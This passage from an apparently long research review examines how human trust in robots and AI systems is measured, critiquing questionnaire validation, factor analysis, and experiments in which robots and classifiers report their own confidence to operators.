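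Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, adapted a questionnaire about people to a robot. Their 200 participants watched a video of a security robot that let two visitors through a checkpoint and fired a dazzling strobe light at a third, who seemed confused. One item about ability was "The robot is very capable of performing its job", and one about benevolence was "The robot is very concerned about others' welfare." Because the participants were onlookers, the benevolence item was about the robot's goodwill towards other people, not towards the participants themselves. It also did not specify whether "others" meant the visitor or the people the robot was guarding.

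The usual measure of consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between pairs, its standardised form is:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Gallimore and colleagues report an alpha of 0.95 for ability, 0.90 for benevolence and 0.76 for integrity. In their review of trust questionnaires, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) recommend at least 0.8 for an established scale, but warn that a value above 0.95 suggests the items repeat one another.

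A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single belief. Suppose five items about skill correlate with each other at 0.7, five about goodwill do the same, and each skill item correlates with each goodwill item at 0.4. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.53, so the ten items together have an alpha of 0.92, even though they measure two beliefs.

### What factor analysis can show

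Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, or factors, that would explain why some items go together. With two factors, the model for each item is:

answer = *a* × *F*₁ + *b* × *F*₂ + error

Here *F*₁ and *F*₂ are a person's scores on the two factors, and the weights *a* and *b*, called loadings, show how strongly the item reflects each one. If the skill items load mainly on *F*₁ and the goodwill items on *F*₂, a researcher will probably name the factors competence and benevolence, but the analysis itself provides only the grouping. An exploratory analysis derives the grouping from the data, while a confirmatory analysis tests one that the researcher specified in advance.

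The number of factors a researcher finds depends partly on how many items the questionnaire has. Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, and keep a component only if it accounts for more variation than one item does. In the example above, with five items of each kind, the component that separates skill from goodwill accounts for as much variation as 1.8 items, so the researcher keeps it. With two items of each kind and the same correlations, it accounts for only as much as 0.9 items, so the researcher would report one undivided trust even though the relation between the two beliefs is the same. Razin and Feigh left three otherwise sound questionnaires out of part of their analysis because those had too few items to establish separate factors.

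Factor analysis can also produce separate factors when people don't hold separate beliefs. Items with similar wording tend to cluster, and so do negative items such as "The system is deceptive", perhaps only because they are negative.

Factor analysis also can't separate beliefs that always rise and fall together in the people studied. If everyone in a study has met only two machines, a skilled one that protects its user and a clumsy one that doesn't, their ratings of skill and goodwill will form one factor. The same people might rate the two qualities very differently if they met a skilled machine that served someone else.

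### From a single score to separate scales

Muir wrote the first published questionnaire about trust in machines, which Muir and Moray used in experiments reported in 1996. It has nine questions, on qualities such as predictability, dependability and faith. "Faith" means confidence that the machine will continue to cope in future, so Razin and Feigh classify the whole questionnaire as measuring belief in competence. The early experiments had only 6 to 12 participants each, too few to show whether people held any other belief separately.

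Jian, Bisantz and Drury based their trust scale on language instead of a theory. They reduced 176 words related to trust to 30, grouped these by how similar people judged them to be, and turned the groups into 12 statements. The scale, published in 2000, became the most widely used in the field and appeared in 21.7% of the studies that Razin and Feigh reviewed.

Jian and colleagues kept the words with the strongest emotional charge, and so dropped "competence" and "predictable". Researchers still often use the scale to measure beliefs about competence, and its scores correlate well with those from competence scales. One item is "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action or output". A pilot could be suspicious of a drone's output because its sensors are poor, but not of its intent, and the answer wouldn't show which one the pilot suspected. Researchers also often alter the scale, although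 *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing a validated questionnaire can easily invalidate it.

The published items are based on how people grouped words when thinking about other people. When they thought about machines, they no longer grouped "integrity" with "honour", and Razin and Feigh suggest that it meant something closer to soundness. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, cite the same experiment as evidence that trust in people and trust in automation are analogous. That may be true overall, but if Razin and Feigh are right, a high integrity rating could mean that a colleague is honest or that a machine is well built.

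Madsen and Gregor's 25-item questionnaire, also from 2000, had separate items for reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. They tested it on only 75 people, and the five factors they found didn't match the five they had proposed. Chancey and Handley adapted the questionnaire in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017) to measure Lee and See's three grounds for trust, using the reliability items for performance, the understandability items for process and the faith items for purpose.

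This three-part version has done better in tests. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, reanalysed answers from 129 students who had flown a simple simulator with an imperfect warning system, and found that performance, process and purpose were distinct factors. In one of the experiments, making the flying harder lowered ratings of the warning system's performance and process but not of its purpose.

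This result may not show that people separate a machine's competence from its benevolence, because the purpose score comes from the old faith items. Razin and Feigh classify those items as general trust, not as a belief about goodwill or shared goals. A student can have faith in a warning system without considering whose interests it serves, and nothing in the simulator gave the students a reason to doubt the system's purpose.

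Yamani and colleagues also found that scores on this questionnaire were only weakly related to scores on Jian and colleagues' scale, and that the distrust items on Jian's scale predicted none of the three factors. Two groups of researchers using different scales could therefore both report a change in "trust" while measuring mostly different things.

### A scale that includes benevolence

Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe a questionnaire for measuring trust in people, robots and even animals. They first expected two kinds of trust, in an agent's capacity and in its moral character. They gave participants 62 words and asked whether each was closer to trusting an agent to complete a task or to trusting it not to put them at risk. The answers suggested four groups, which Malle and Ullman called capable, reliable,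 ethical and sincere. The first version of the questionnaire therefore had no benevolence scale. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists a reliability test for that version but no validity test.

In his doctoral research, Ullman then added terms such as "kind" and "looks out for others". He asked 92 people to sort 41 terms into two to six unlabelled groups and then name the groups. About three quarters used four or more groups, although fewer would have been less work. Their names for the groups included "competent", "dependable", "moral", "honest" and "caring", and the sorting supported a fifth group for benevolence.

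*Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the items in the resulting second version:

| Scale | Items | Broader score | Closest belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent | Performance trust | Competence |
| Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous | Performance trust | Competence |
| Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity | Moral trust | Integrity |
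| Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid | Moral trust | Integrity |
| Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill | Moral trust | Benevolence |

Eight of the twelve moral items concern integrity. If a robot is caught in a lie and its ratings on those eight items fall by 1.5 points each, its moral trust score falls by one point, even if everyone thinks it is as kind as before. The moral score alone therefore can't show whether people have come to doubt the robot's goodwill or its honesty. This makes it hard to interpret results such as those in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), an experiment with 14 usable participants. After a robot violated their trust, moral trust fell significantly, but performance trust did not fall significantly.

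The sorting study shows that people distinguish the *words* "kind" and "skilled", but not that they judge a particular robot's kindness and skill separately. Malle and Ullman report that when people rate an actual agent, the scales often correlate above 0.50, and principal component analysis usually finds only two components.

A better test is to give people information about one quality and see which ratings change. In the last study of Ullman's dissertation, people rated a robot or a person and then received new information about them. Information about kindness changed benevolence ratings more than it changed the other ratings, and benevolence ratings changed more after information about kindness than after information about other qualities, such as reliability or sincerity. So people can update a belief about benevolence separately, even if their ratings are usually correlated.

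*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) points out that the validation studies described robots to participants in sentences, and the ratings may not work the same way in real encounters. A pilot has to work out whether a drone is kind from what it does, rather than reading it in a description.

### Which beliefs recur across questionnaires

Razin and Feigh collected 173 experimental studies published up to June 2021 and found 62 trust questionnaires in them. Twelve of these accounted for nearly half of all use, but researchers in a third of the studies wrote their own. Nearly half of the questionnaires had either no published test of reliability or validity, or only a Cronbach's alpha.

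Among the questionnaires with several factors, 25 had adequate tests. Razin and Feigh grouped similar factors that had different names and counted how often each appeared. Nineteen questionnaires had a competence factor. Fifteen had what Razin and Feigh call affective trust, the belief that the machine will support one's goals, and nine had structural trust, the belief that it will keep to norms, laws and agreements. These three factors are close to what this report calls competence, benevolence and integrity beliefs. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, similarly divide robot studies, but into only two groups, those about performance and those about relationships.

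So a belief about goodwill or shared goals often forms a separate factor, though less often than competence does. The count of 15 is generous because it includes factors ranging from full benevolence to the mere expectation that an online shop won't exploit its customers. It also includes beliefs about developers' intentions, which may have little to do with the machine itself. In Körber's questionnaire, items about developers' intentions merged with items about whether the system was understandable and predictable, rather than forming a separate factor.

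Razin and Feigh also combined the statistical relations reported in 15 studies. With the other measured factors held constant, general trust in a machine had a partial correlation of 0.47 with the competence belief, 0.40 with structural trust and 0.37 with affective trust. The differences are small enough that Razin and Feigh think it may be a mistake to measure competence alone. But the links with competence and affective trust varied widely in strength between studies, so the ranking is uncertain.

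### Why the ratings go together

Razin and Feigh report a partial correlation of 0.66 between affective trust and the competence belief, the relation that matters most here. People who think a machine supports their goals also tend to think it can do the job. The estimate comes from only two sources, which differed a good deal. The confidence interval printed beside it, 0.27 to 0.59, looks like a copying error, because it doesn't contain the estimate and is identical to the interval in the row above.

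Even if the correlation of 0.66 is right, people could still hold two separate beliefs. Height and weight are correlated too, but they are different things. People might also have good reason to link competence and goodwill. A company that cares about its users will probably test its machines more carefully, so evidence of one quality can be evidence of the other.

A general liking for the machine could also produce the correlation. Suppose people's beliefs about a drone's skill and goodwill are unrelated, but each rating is the sum of the relevant belief and how much the person likes the drone. If the beliefs and liking all vary equally, half the variation in each rating comes from liking, and the two ratings will correlate at 0.5, which is about the level Malle and Ullman often see between their scales.

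Random error, by contrast, makes related beliefs look more separate than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.66 would imply a correlation of about 0.83 between the beliefs themselves. The correction doesn't remove the effect of liking, because liking consistently influences both ratings.

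Questionnaires can measure liking separately from benevolence. Eleven of the 25 well-tested questionnaires in Razin and Feigh's review had a factor for emotional response, with items about whether the machine seemed warm, friendly or pleasant. Razin and Feigh also cite work by Merritt in which liking could entirely account for people's early use of a system, before they had learned how far to trust it. A researcher who measures liking can check whether benevolence ratings still predict anything once liking is held constant.

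Many social psychologists think that warmth and competence dominate first impressions of other people. Warmth includes both how friendly someone seems and how good their intentions seem, so research on these two qualities can easily confuse liking with benevolence. Li and colleagues apply this kind of research to AI, and describe people extending social habits to machines. For example, people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices, and preferred security robots that seemed male or introverted. This makes it plausible that people would rate an AI system's warmth as readily as a person's. But a driver may find a parking app's cheerful voice very warm while knowing that the app is run for the council.

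### Questions that don't fit the machine

Some people refuse to rate a machine's kindness. Malle and Ullman let participants answer "Does Not Fit" to any item, and found that people chose this more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral scales. They cite research in which people who read about a non-humanoid robot in a fire evacuation often said that items such as "This robot is principled" didn't apply to that robot or to robots in general. When the scenario changed to a game with a humanoid robot, people gave these answers at a different rate, even for items that people had said didn't apply to any robot. People's views about which qualities a robot can have are evidently not very fixed.

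These answers make averages harder to interpret. Suppose 100 pilots rate a drone's kindness from 1 to 7, and 60 of them answer "Does Not Fit" while the other 40 give it an average of 5. The published score is 5, but it describes only the minority who think a drone can be kind. Without the "Does Not Fit" option, the 60 might all choose 4 to show they have no opinion, and the average would be 4.4. Or they might all choose 1 because they think no machine can be kind. The average would then be 2.6, which would look like serious doubt about this particular drone's goodwill.

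Razin and Feigh therefore advise against calling the factor benevolence, which may imply that a machine is caring and capable of goodwill. They prefer to ask whether the machine supports the person's goals. This question suits many machines better, but it is closer to a question about competence. A pilot might deny that a drone supports the mission because it keeps missing its targets. The question also leaves out the difference between a person's goals and interests, which Razin and Feigh acknowledge. A car that won't start for a drunk driver blocks the driver's goal for the sake of the driver's safety.

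*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the related concern that questionnaires written for people or for automation may miss what is distinctive about teams that include autonomous agents. In the drone example, items about kindness assume too much about the drone, and items about reliability leave out the pilot's main worry. A better item might be "If the mission and my safety conflicted, this drone would put my safety first." A pilot can answer that without deciding whether a drone has feelings or intentions, and a very skilled drone could still get a low rating.

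Even when worded carefully, such items may change the beliefs they are meant to measure. Razin and Feigh warn that asking about deception, or even mentioning trust, can make people suspicious. A pilot who had never considered that the drone might abandon anyone could start to worry after reading the item about safety. If the pilot's rating then fell between flights, the researcher could not tell whether the drone or the questionnaire was responsible without a comparison group that answered the same questions but did not fly.

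## Experiments with robots that forecast their own success

Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have developed software that lets a robot simulate a task before starting it and tell its operator how well the task is likely to go. In their experiments, some people saw these forecasts and others didn't. The researchers measured trust by how people rated the robot, and reliance by how far they let it act on its own. The forecasts and most of the ratings concern competence.

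### Five grounds for confidence

The method is called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) explains it with an imaginary truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A supervisor who knows little about the truck's software must decide whether to send it out. The delivery could fail because the gang is too close, but also because the software plans badly or has an inaccurate model of the gang's behavior. The method therefore divides the truck's confidence into five factors.

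| Factor | Question about the truck |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment with user intent | Has the software translated the supervisor's wishes into the right goals and priorities? |
| Model and data validity | Does its model of the roads and the gang match what really happens? |
| Solver quality | Is its route planning good enough for this delivery? |
| Outcome assessment | Given the model and the plan, how well is the delivery likely to go? |
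| Historical performance | How did similar deliveries go in the past? |

Alignment is the only factor that concerns shared intent. A low score would indicate that the truck was pursuing goals other than the supervisor's. It wouldn't show whether the software had misinterpreted the instructions or the maker had deliberately given it other priorities. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for checking whether software has captured all of a user's goals. The experiments with people used only outcome assessment and solver quality.

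Solver quality compares the robot's planner with a stronger one that needs too much computing power to run on the robot. A score of 1 means the two do equally well, and 0 means the robot's planner is far worse. In one set of simulations, planners that looked about nine moves ahead did well on a network with 13 junctions but badly on one with 45.

This factor can also explain a bad forecast. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, a truck was on an easy road network, but its software hadn't finished working out a plan. Every simulated delivery went badly, so the outcome assessment was correctly at its minimum. A supervisor who saw only that score might have blamed the roads instead of the unfinished plan.

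### Calculating a forecast

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) used outcome assessment for a robot that crossed a grid to reach a goal. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for driving into a crater, and lost 1 for every move. Its software simulated each task 100 times and compared the scores with the lowest score the user would accept, which the researchers set at 0.

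Suppose the robot reaches the goal after 30 moves in 80 of the simulated runs, scoring +70, and falls into a crater after 10 moves in the other 20, scoring −110. The software averages the gains above the threshold and the losses below it over all 100 runs:

*G* = 0.8 × 70 = 56

*L* = 0.2 × 110 = 22

The ratio *G*/*L* is about 2.5. This ratio could be anything from zero to infinity, so the software squashes it into a score between −1 and 1. The formula in Israelsen and colleagues is:

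score = 2 / (1 + e^(−*k* ln(*G*/*L*))) − 1

The constant *k* sets how steeply the score changes around an even ratio. With *k* = 1, the formula simplifies to (*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*), which gives 34/78, or about 0.44. If gains and losses are equal, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score is 2/2 − 1 = 0. The score is 1 if every run beats the threshold and −1 if every run falls short.

(The version printed in Conlon and colleagues omits the logarithm and can reach only half of this range. Taken literally, it would give an even ratio a score of 0.46 and never produce a negative one. Their robots did report "bad" and "very bad" confidence on the basis of the calculation, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the software.)

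Finally, the software turns the score into words. A score of 0.44 becomes "good", and the operator reads that the robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal. If every success is worth +70 and every failure −110, as in the example, the labels correspond to these chances of success:

| Score | Reported confidence | Chance of success in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to −0.75 | Very bad | Below 18% |
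| −0.75 to −0.25 | Bad | 18% to 49% |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | Fair | 49% to 72% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Good | 72% to 92% |
| 0.75 to 1 | Very good | Above 92% |

The score depends on how good the successes are and how bad the failures are, as well as how likely each is, so it isn't a probability. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a machine with equal chances of scoring +25 and −5. Its ratio is 5 and its score about 0.67, so it would report "good" confidence despite failing half the time. The score also depends on the user's threshold. If the user of the robot in the worked example required at least 50 points, the same 100 runs would give a score of −0.33, and the report would change from "good" to "bad".

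This makes it hard to say whether such a report is calibrated. A simpler variant counts only how many runs clear the threshold, regardless of the size of the gains and losses. Here that gives odds of 80 to 20, or an 80% chance of success, which researchers can check against real results. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and a lower score is better. A robot that always forecasts 80% scores 0.16 if it succeeds 80% of the time, but 0.34 if it succeeds only half the time.

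A robot needs this kind of outside check because the simulated runs come from its own model of the world. If the model leaves out the craters, the robot will fall into them and its forecasts will be too confident. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate how good they are.

### What the forecasts changed

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Each participant supervised a simulated robot on a map that showed only the robot's surroundings and the places it had already explored. Participants could let the robot drive itself, steer it or abort the mission, and could switch between automatic and manual driving at any time. Craters ended the task in failure, and debris knocked the robot off course when it was driving itself.

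Participants started each task with 5 points towards a cash bonus. They lost all 5 if the robot failed, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Letting a capable robot drive was therefore the best choice, but relying on it where it was likely to fail risked all 5 points.

The researchers randomly gave each participant a robot that drove well or one that drove erratically, ignoring its plan half the time and picking a random action instead. They also randomly assigned participants to see either informed reports, which came from the calculation above, or labels that the software picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks without any report. After each group of four tasks, participants rated the robot on the capability and reliability scales of the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, which both measure the competence belief.

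Informed reports reduced failures compared with no report (p < .0001). People aborted more missions when the robot gave a report, and aborting was often sensible. Steering by hand for 30 moves carried the same penalty as aborting, so someone who expected the robot to fail far from the goal had little reason to continue.

The effect on trust was much weaker. Ratings were slightly higher with informed reports than with none, but the difference wasn't significant for capability (p = .06) or reliability (p = .25). Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Participants evidently judged the robot's competence mainly by how it drove.

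Conlon and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the questions to be about the robot's driving rather than its ability to judge itself. Another possible reason is that the forecasts left out the random actions taken by half the participants' robots. The paper describes software that simulated the robot's intended plan, and it doesn't mention simulating those actions. If so, the "informed" reports of the erratic robots forecast how a good driver would do. Participants with those robots would have seen too many confident forecasts followed by failures, which could have cancelled some of the benefit to trust.

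The reports had a clear effect on reliance. The researchers measured how participants shared control with the robot:

control share = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (all moves)

If the robot made 30 moves and the participant made 10, the control share would be 0.5. Participants gave the robot significantly more control after "fair", "good" or "very good" reports than after "bad" or "very bad" ones. This was a reasonable cutoff given the scoring. A participant who let the robot do all the driving kept 5 points if it succeeded and none if it failed, while aborting at the start left 2 points. Letting the robot drive was therefore better than aborting if its chance of success was above 40%, and in the worked example "fair" begins at about 49%.

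Participants tended to follow the robot's reports even when the reports were random. The main test combined informed and random reports, so it doesn't show how strong the effect was for random ones alone. The result is still worrying, because people evidently change how much they rely on a robot based on its reports, even when those reports contain no information about the task.

The experiment doesn't show how the random reports affected people's belief in the robot's honesty. A robot that reports "very good" confidence and then drives into a crater may seem incompetent, boastful or both. The questionnaire's sincerity scale might have detected the difference, but the researchers used only the two competence scales. They also left the random reports out of their statistical test of trust.

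### Problems with the analysis

The trust analysis appears to treat several ratings by one person as if they came from different people. A t-test's degrees of freedom roughly equal the number of observations it treats as independent. A test comparing two groups that total 155 people can have at most 153 degrees of freedom, but the paper gives about 1,150 for the comparison of good and erratic driving and about 600 for the comparison of informed and absent reports. Counting the same person more than once usually makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

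The effect of driving is large enough to remain significant even if each of the 155 people is counted only once. An effect of one standard deviation would still give a t-value of about 6, far above the 2 or so needed for significance.

The comparison of failures has a similar problem, since it treats 904 tasks as independent even though each person did four in each condition. Dividing its test statistic by three would be a severe correction for this, and the result would still be just significant. But the effect may be smaller than the reported 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), because the paper's own test figures give 0.15.

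The effect of a better analysis on the trust result is harder to predict. Repeated counting exaggerates certainty, but the test also ignored that everyone who saw informed reports had rated a robot without them too. Comparing each person's two ratings might have revealed a difference that the test missed. On the other hand, the researchers tested only for a rise in trust, and a test for a change in either direction would have doubled the p-value for capability to .12. The study gives no good evidence that informed reports raise trust, but it can't rule out a modest rise.

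### Better decisions without more trust

People could use a robot better without trusting it more, because a forecast concerns one task, while a questionnaire usually measures trust in the robot in general.

McGinley and Ahmed's *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* describes an earlier experiment with the doughnut truck, in which 255 people each decided whether to dispatch it on 30 deliveries. They gained 1 point if the truck arrived, lost 1 if the gang caught it, and lost 0.25 if they kept it at home. Dispatching the truck therefore gave the higher expected score whenever its chance of arriving was above 37.5%.

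Suppose the truck has a 90% chance of success on half of the maps and a 10% chance on the other half, and the supervisor can't tell the maps apart. The overall success rate is 50%, so the supervisor should dispatch the truck every time, for an average score of 0. If the truck accurately reports which kind of map it faces, the supervisor can send it out on the easy maps, gaining 0.8 points on average, and keep it home on the hard ones, losing 0.25. Over 30 deliveries, half of each kind, the expected total rises from 0 to about 8 points. This improvement doesn't require any change in the supervisor's belief about the truck's overall success rate, which may have been correct from the start.

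The reports let people's trust vary with the task, which makes it more specific in Lee and See's sense. If participants rated their trust before each delivery, the ratings should go up on easy maps and down on hard ones. A single rating at the end would average out these changes.

The results of the truck experiment fit this account. Some supervisors saw the outcome assessment, some saw the solver quality, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. McGinley and Ahmed write that the reports strongly improved the score, had a weaker positive effect on trust, and barely changed how long people took to decide. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the group that saw both reports did significantly better than the others and trusted the truck slightly more.

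Israelsen and colleagues take the small rise in trust as a sign that supervisors' expectations were reasonably calibrated to the truck's abilities, and that simply having a report hadn't inflated their trust. That may be true, but a small rise isn't evidence of calibration by itself, because trust could rise slightly from a level that was already too high. To test calibration, the researchers would have to ask supervisors how often they expected the truck to arrive and compare the answers with how often it did.

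*'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), another paper from the Colorado group, also compared calculated reports with random ones. In later work, the group says this paper found improvements in both performance and trust. The evidence on trust is therefore mixed even within this group's work, but the evidence that the reports help people decide when to rely on a robot is more consistent.

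### Updating a forecast during the task

A forecast made before a task can soon become out of date. If a wall collapses across the robot's route, its earlier report of "very good" confidence may encourage the operator to rely on the robot when they shouldn't. Repeating the simulations every second would keep the forecast current but take too much computing.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) proposed that a robot repeat its forecast only when something surprising happens. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tested the idea in simulation and on a real wheeled robot. Each second, the software compares the robot's position with the positions its model predicted, and adds up the probabilities of all results at least as unlikely as the actual one. For example, if the model predicted a 96% chance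 that the robot would have moved on and a 4% chance that it would be standing still, and it is standing still, the total is 0.04. When the total falls below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05, the software runs new simulations and gives the operator a new report.

In the simulated tests, each check for surprise took about 0.003 seconds and each new forecast about 46 seconds. A higher threshold triggered more forecasts, which made the reports more accurate but used more computing time. A robot crossing a laboratory can wait 46 seconds, but a pilot whose drone has just met an unexpected threat could not.

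The researchers then demonstrated the system ten times with a person supervising. Each time, somebody put a cardboard box in the robot's way. The robot stopped, ran new simulations and reported "very bad" confidence, so the supervisor steered it around the box. After another set of simulations it reported "very good" confidence, and the supervisor let it drive the rest of the way.

Israelsen and colleagues cite this work among studies with human participants that had similar findings to the truck experiment. But the only supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew exactly how the system worked, and nobody measured trust. The demonstration shows that the system can produce a timely warning, and Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir call for full studies with human participants. Such studies could also test how people react when a robot revises its forecast. An operator might think better of a robot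 that withdraws a confident forecast, or might wonder why the first forecast was so confident.

### When better self-assessment raises trust

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at HRL Laboratories, a California research company, that found a much larger effect on trust. Participants worked with an image classifier to label pictures of things such as birds, ships and trucks. For each picture, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The screen then showed the classifier's label and its confidence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the classifier so far.

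Every participant labelled 50 pictures with each of two classifiers. Each classifier was right 80% of the time, but they calculated confidence differently. The "unaware" classifier used the probability it assigned to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The "aware" classifier used a second neural network, trained to give a value near 1 when the label was right and near 0 when it was wrong.

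The researchers ran the experiment twice, with eight participants each time. Trust was about 34% higher for the aware classifier in the first round and about 52% higher in the second, which the paper summarises as an improvement of about 40%. Team performance improved by about 5%.

In the first round, the team labelled 95% of the pictures correctly with the aware classifier and 90% with the unaware one. Participants missed an average of 2.4 of the classifier's mistakes per 50 pictures when it was aware and 4.8 when it was unaware, which accounts for the whole difference. They also took over unnecessarily about four times with the aware classifier, compared with nine with the unaware one.

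This need not contradict Conlon and colleagues, whose informed reports barely changed trust, because they compared good reports with no reports, while Warmsley and colleagues compared good reports with poor ones. In the latter study, participants saw the unaware classifier's confidence next to its labels and could repeatedly see it give wrong labels with high confidence. The difference in trust may have arisen because good self-assessment raised it, poor self-assessment lowered it, or both. A third classifier that did not report its confidence would have helped to separate these explanations.

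Participants also rated the aware classifier as the better performer after the first round, although the two were equally accurate. They may have mistakenly believed it was better at labelling pictures, but they may also have been fairly judging its usefulness. If a classifier asks for help on most of the pictures it would get wrong, its remaining labels deserve more trust than those of a classifier that asks at the wrong times. A single trust rating can't show which of these judgements changed, or whether participants also thought the aware classifier was more honest.

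The study had only 16 participants, all engineers and scientists at the company with experience of AI. The company's researchers have also applied for a patent on the system. The effect was statistically strong in both rounds, but people who know less about AI might not notice as easily that a classifier's confidence is unreliable.

The calculation behind the confidence figure also helped decide when the classifier asked for help, so participants who worked with the aware classifier got better-timed requests as well as better figures. They may have trusted it more because it was easier to work with, and might have done so even if the screen had not shown its confidence.

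The requests also depended partly on how willing the participant seemed to help. In the first round, the classifier asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold that started at 50%. The software lowered this threshold by five points whenever a participant ignored a request, and raised it by five points whenever a participant stepped in without being asked. In the second round, another neural network decided when to ask, using the classifier's confidence and an estimate of the participant's trust to predict whether the participant would help. The classifier could therefore be equally confident about two pictures but ask for help with one and announce that it needed none with the other, because the estimate of the participant's trust had changed. This may be an efficient way to divide the work, but it makes the message a less reliable indication of the classifier's confidence. The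 participants knew only that the machine would ask for help when it was unsure of its label.

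## Experiments with a scout robot that states its confidence

Researchers at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory have also studied confidence reports by comparing robots that give the same advice and differ only in what they say about it. Their online game pairs a person with a simulated scout robot to search the buildings of a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, using a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It then reports the building as safe or dangerous, and some versions add a sentence such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

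The player must decide whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear works against every threat but takes time to put on and take off. Afterwards, players rate the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity. The researchers have published each kind of robot's average rating only for ability, so most of their evidence concerns beliefs about competence.

### Where the percentage comes from

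In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill based the robot's reasoning on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. The robot can't directly observe whether gunmen are inside a building. It starts with a probability that they are and revises it after each sensor reading, using a model of how often each sensor misses a threat or gives a false alarm. The confidence it reports is the resulting probability that its verdict is right.

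Some versions of the robot had a faulty camera that failed to detect gunmen. The robot's model had no way to represent a broken sensor, so it kept treating the camera as mostly reliable. Its confidence still fell when it made a mistake, and some invented figures show why. Suppose the robot expects gunmen in 20% of buildings. It assumes that its camera misses gunmen 10% of the time and never gives a false alarm, and that its microphone picks up hostile talk in 80% of buildings with gunmen and 5% of those without. In a building with gunmen, the broken camera shows nothing, but the microphone picks up hostile talk. The robot compares the two possibilities:

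gunmen: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016

no gunmen: 0.8 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.040

P(no gunmen) = 0.040 / 0.056 = 0.71

The robot wrongly calls the building with gunmen safe, but with only 71% confidence. In a building without gunmen, the camera and microphone usually agree, and the robot's confidence is above 99%. Without the microphone, it would be 98% confident in both buildings, so the useful drop in confidence depends on a working second sensor.

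### A faulty robot and a perfect one

In the 2016 experiment, each participant worked with one robot for three missions of eight buildings. Some robots were always right, while others had the faulty camera and were wrong about one call in six, always by calling a dangerous building safe. A player who entered a dangerous building without the gear died and had to search the whole town again. The analysis covered 140 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. A decision counted as correct if the player wore the gear in a dangerous building or went without it in a safe one.

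| Robot | Confidence report | Rated ability (1 to 7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | No | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Yes | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Perfect | No | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Perfect | Yes | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |

The reports significantly improved every measure in the table for the faulty robot, except how often people followed its recommendations. They made no significant difference to any measure for the perfect robot.

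Someone who always obeyed the faulty robot would have made the correct decision about 83% of the time. People who saw no confidence reports were right only 72% of the time. They could see that the robot made mistakes but couldn't tell when to expect one, and they often overruled it when it was right.

The comparison has some weaknesses. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports results for 202 people, evidently including the same groups, since the averages match. According to that paper, the researchers tested the robots without explanations in a first round and added the confidence reports in a second, so they didn't assign people to the reports purely at random. They also excluded 18 people for incomplete data, all of whom had worked with robots that gave some kind of explanation. If those people quit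 out of frustration, the ones who remained may have been unusually satisfied.

The questions may also have changed between rounds. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang reanalysed the data in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) and had complete answers about ability from only 78 people, roughly the number in the second round.

### Higher ratings but less obedience

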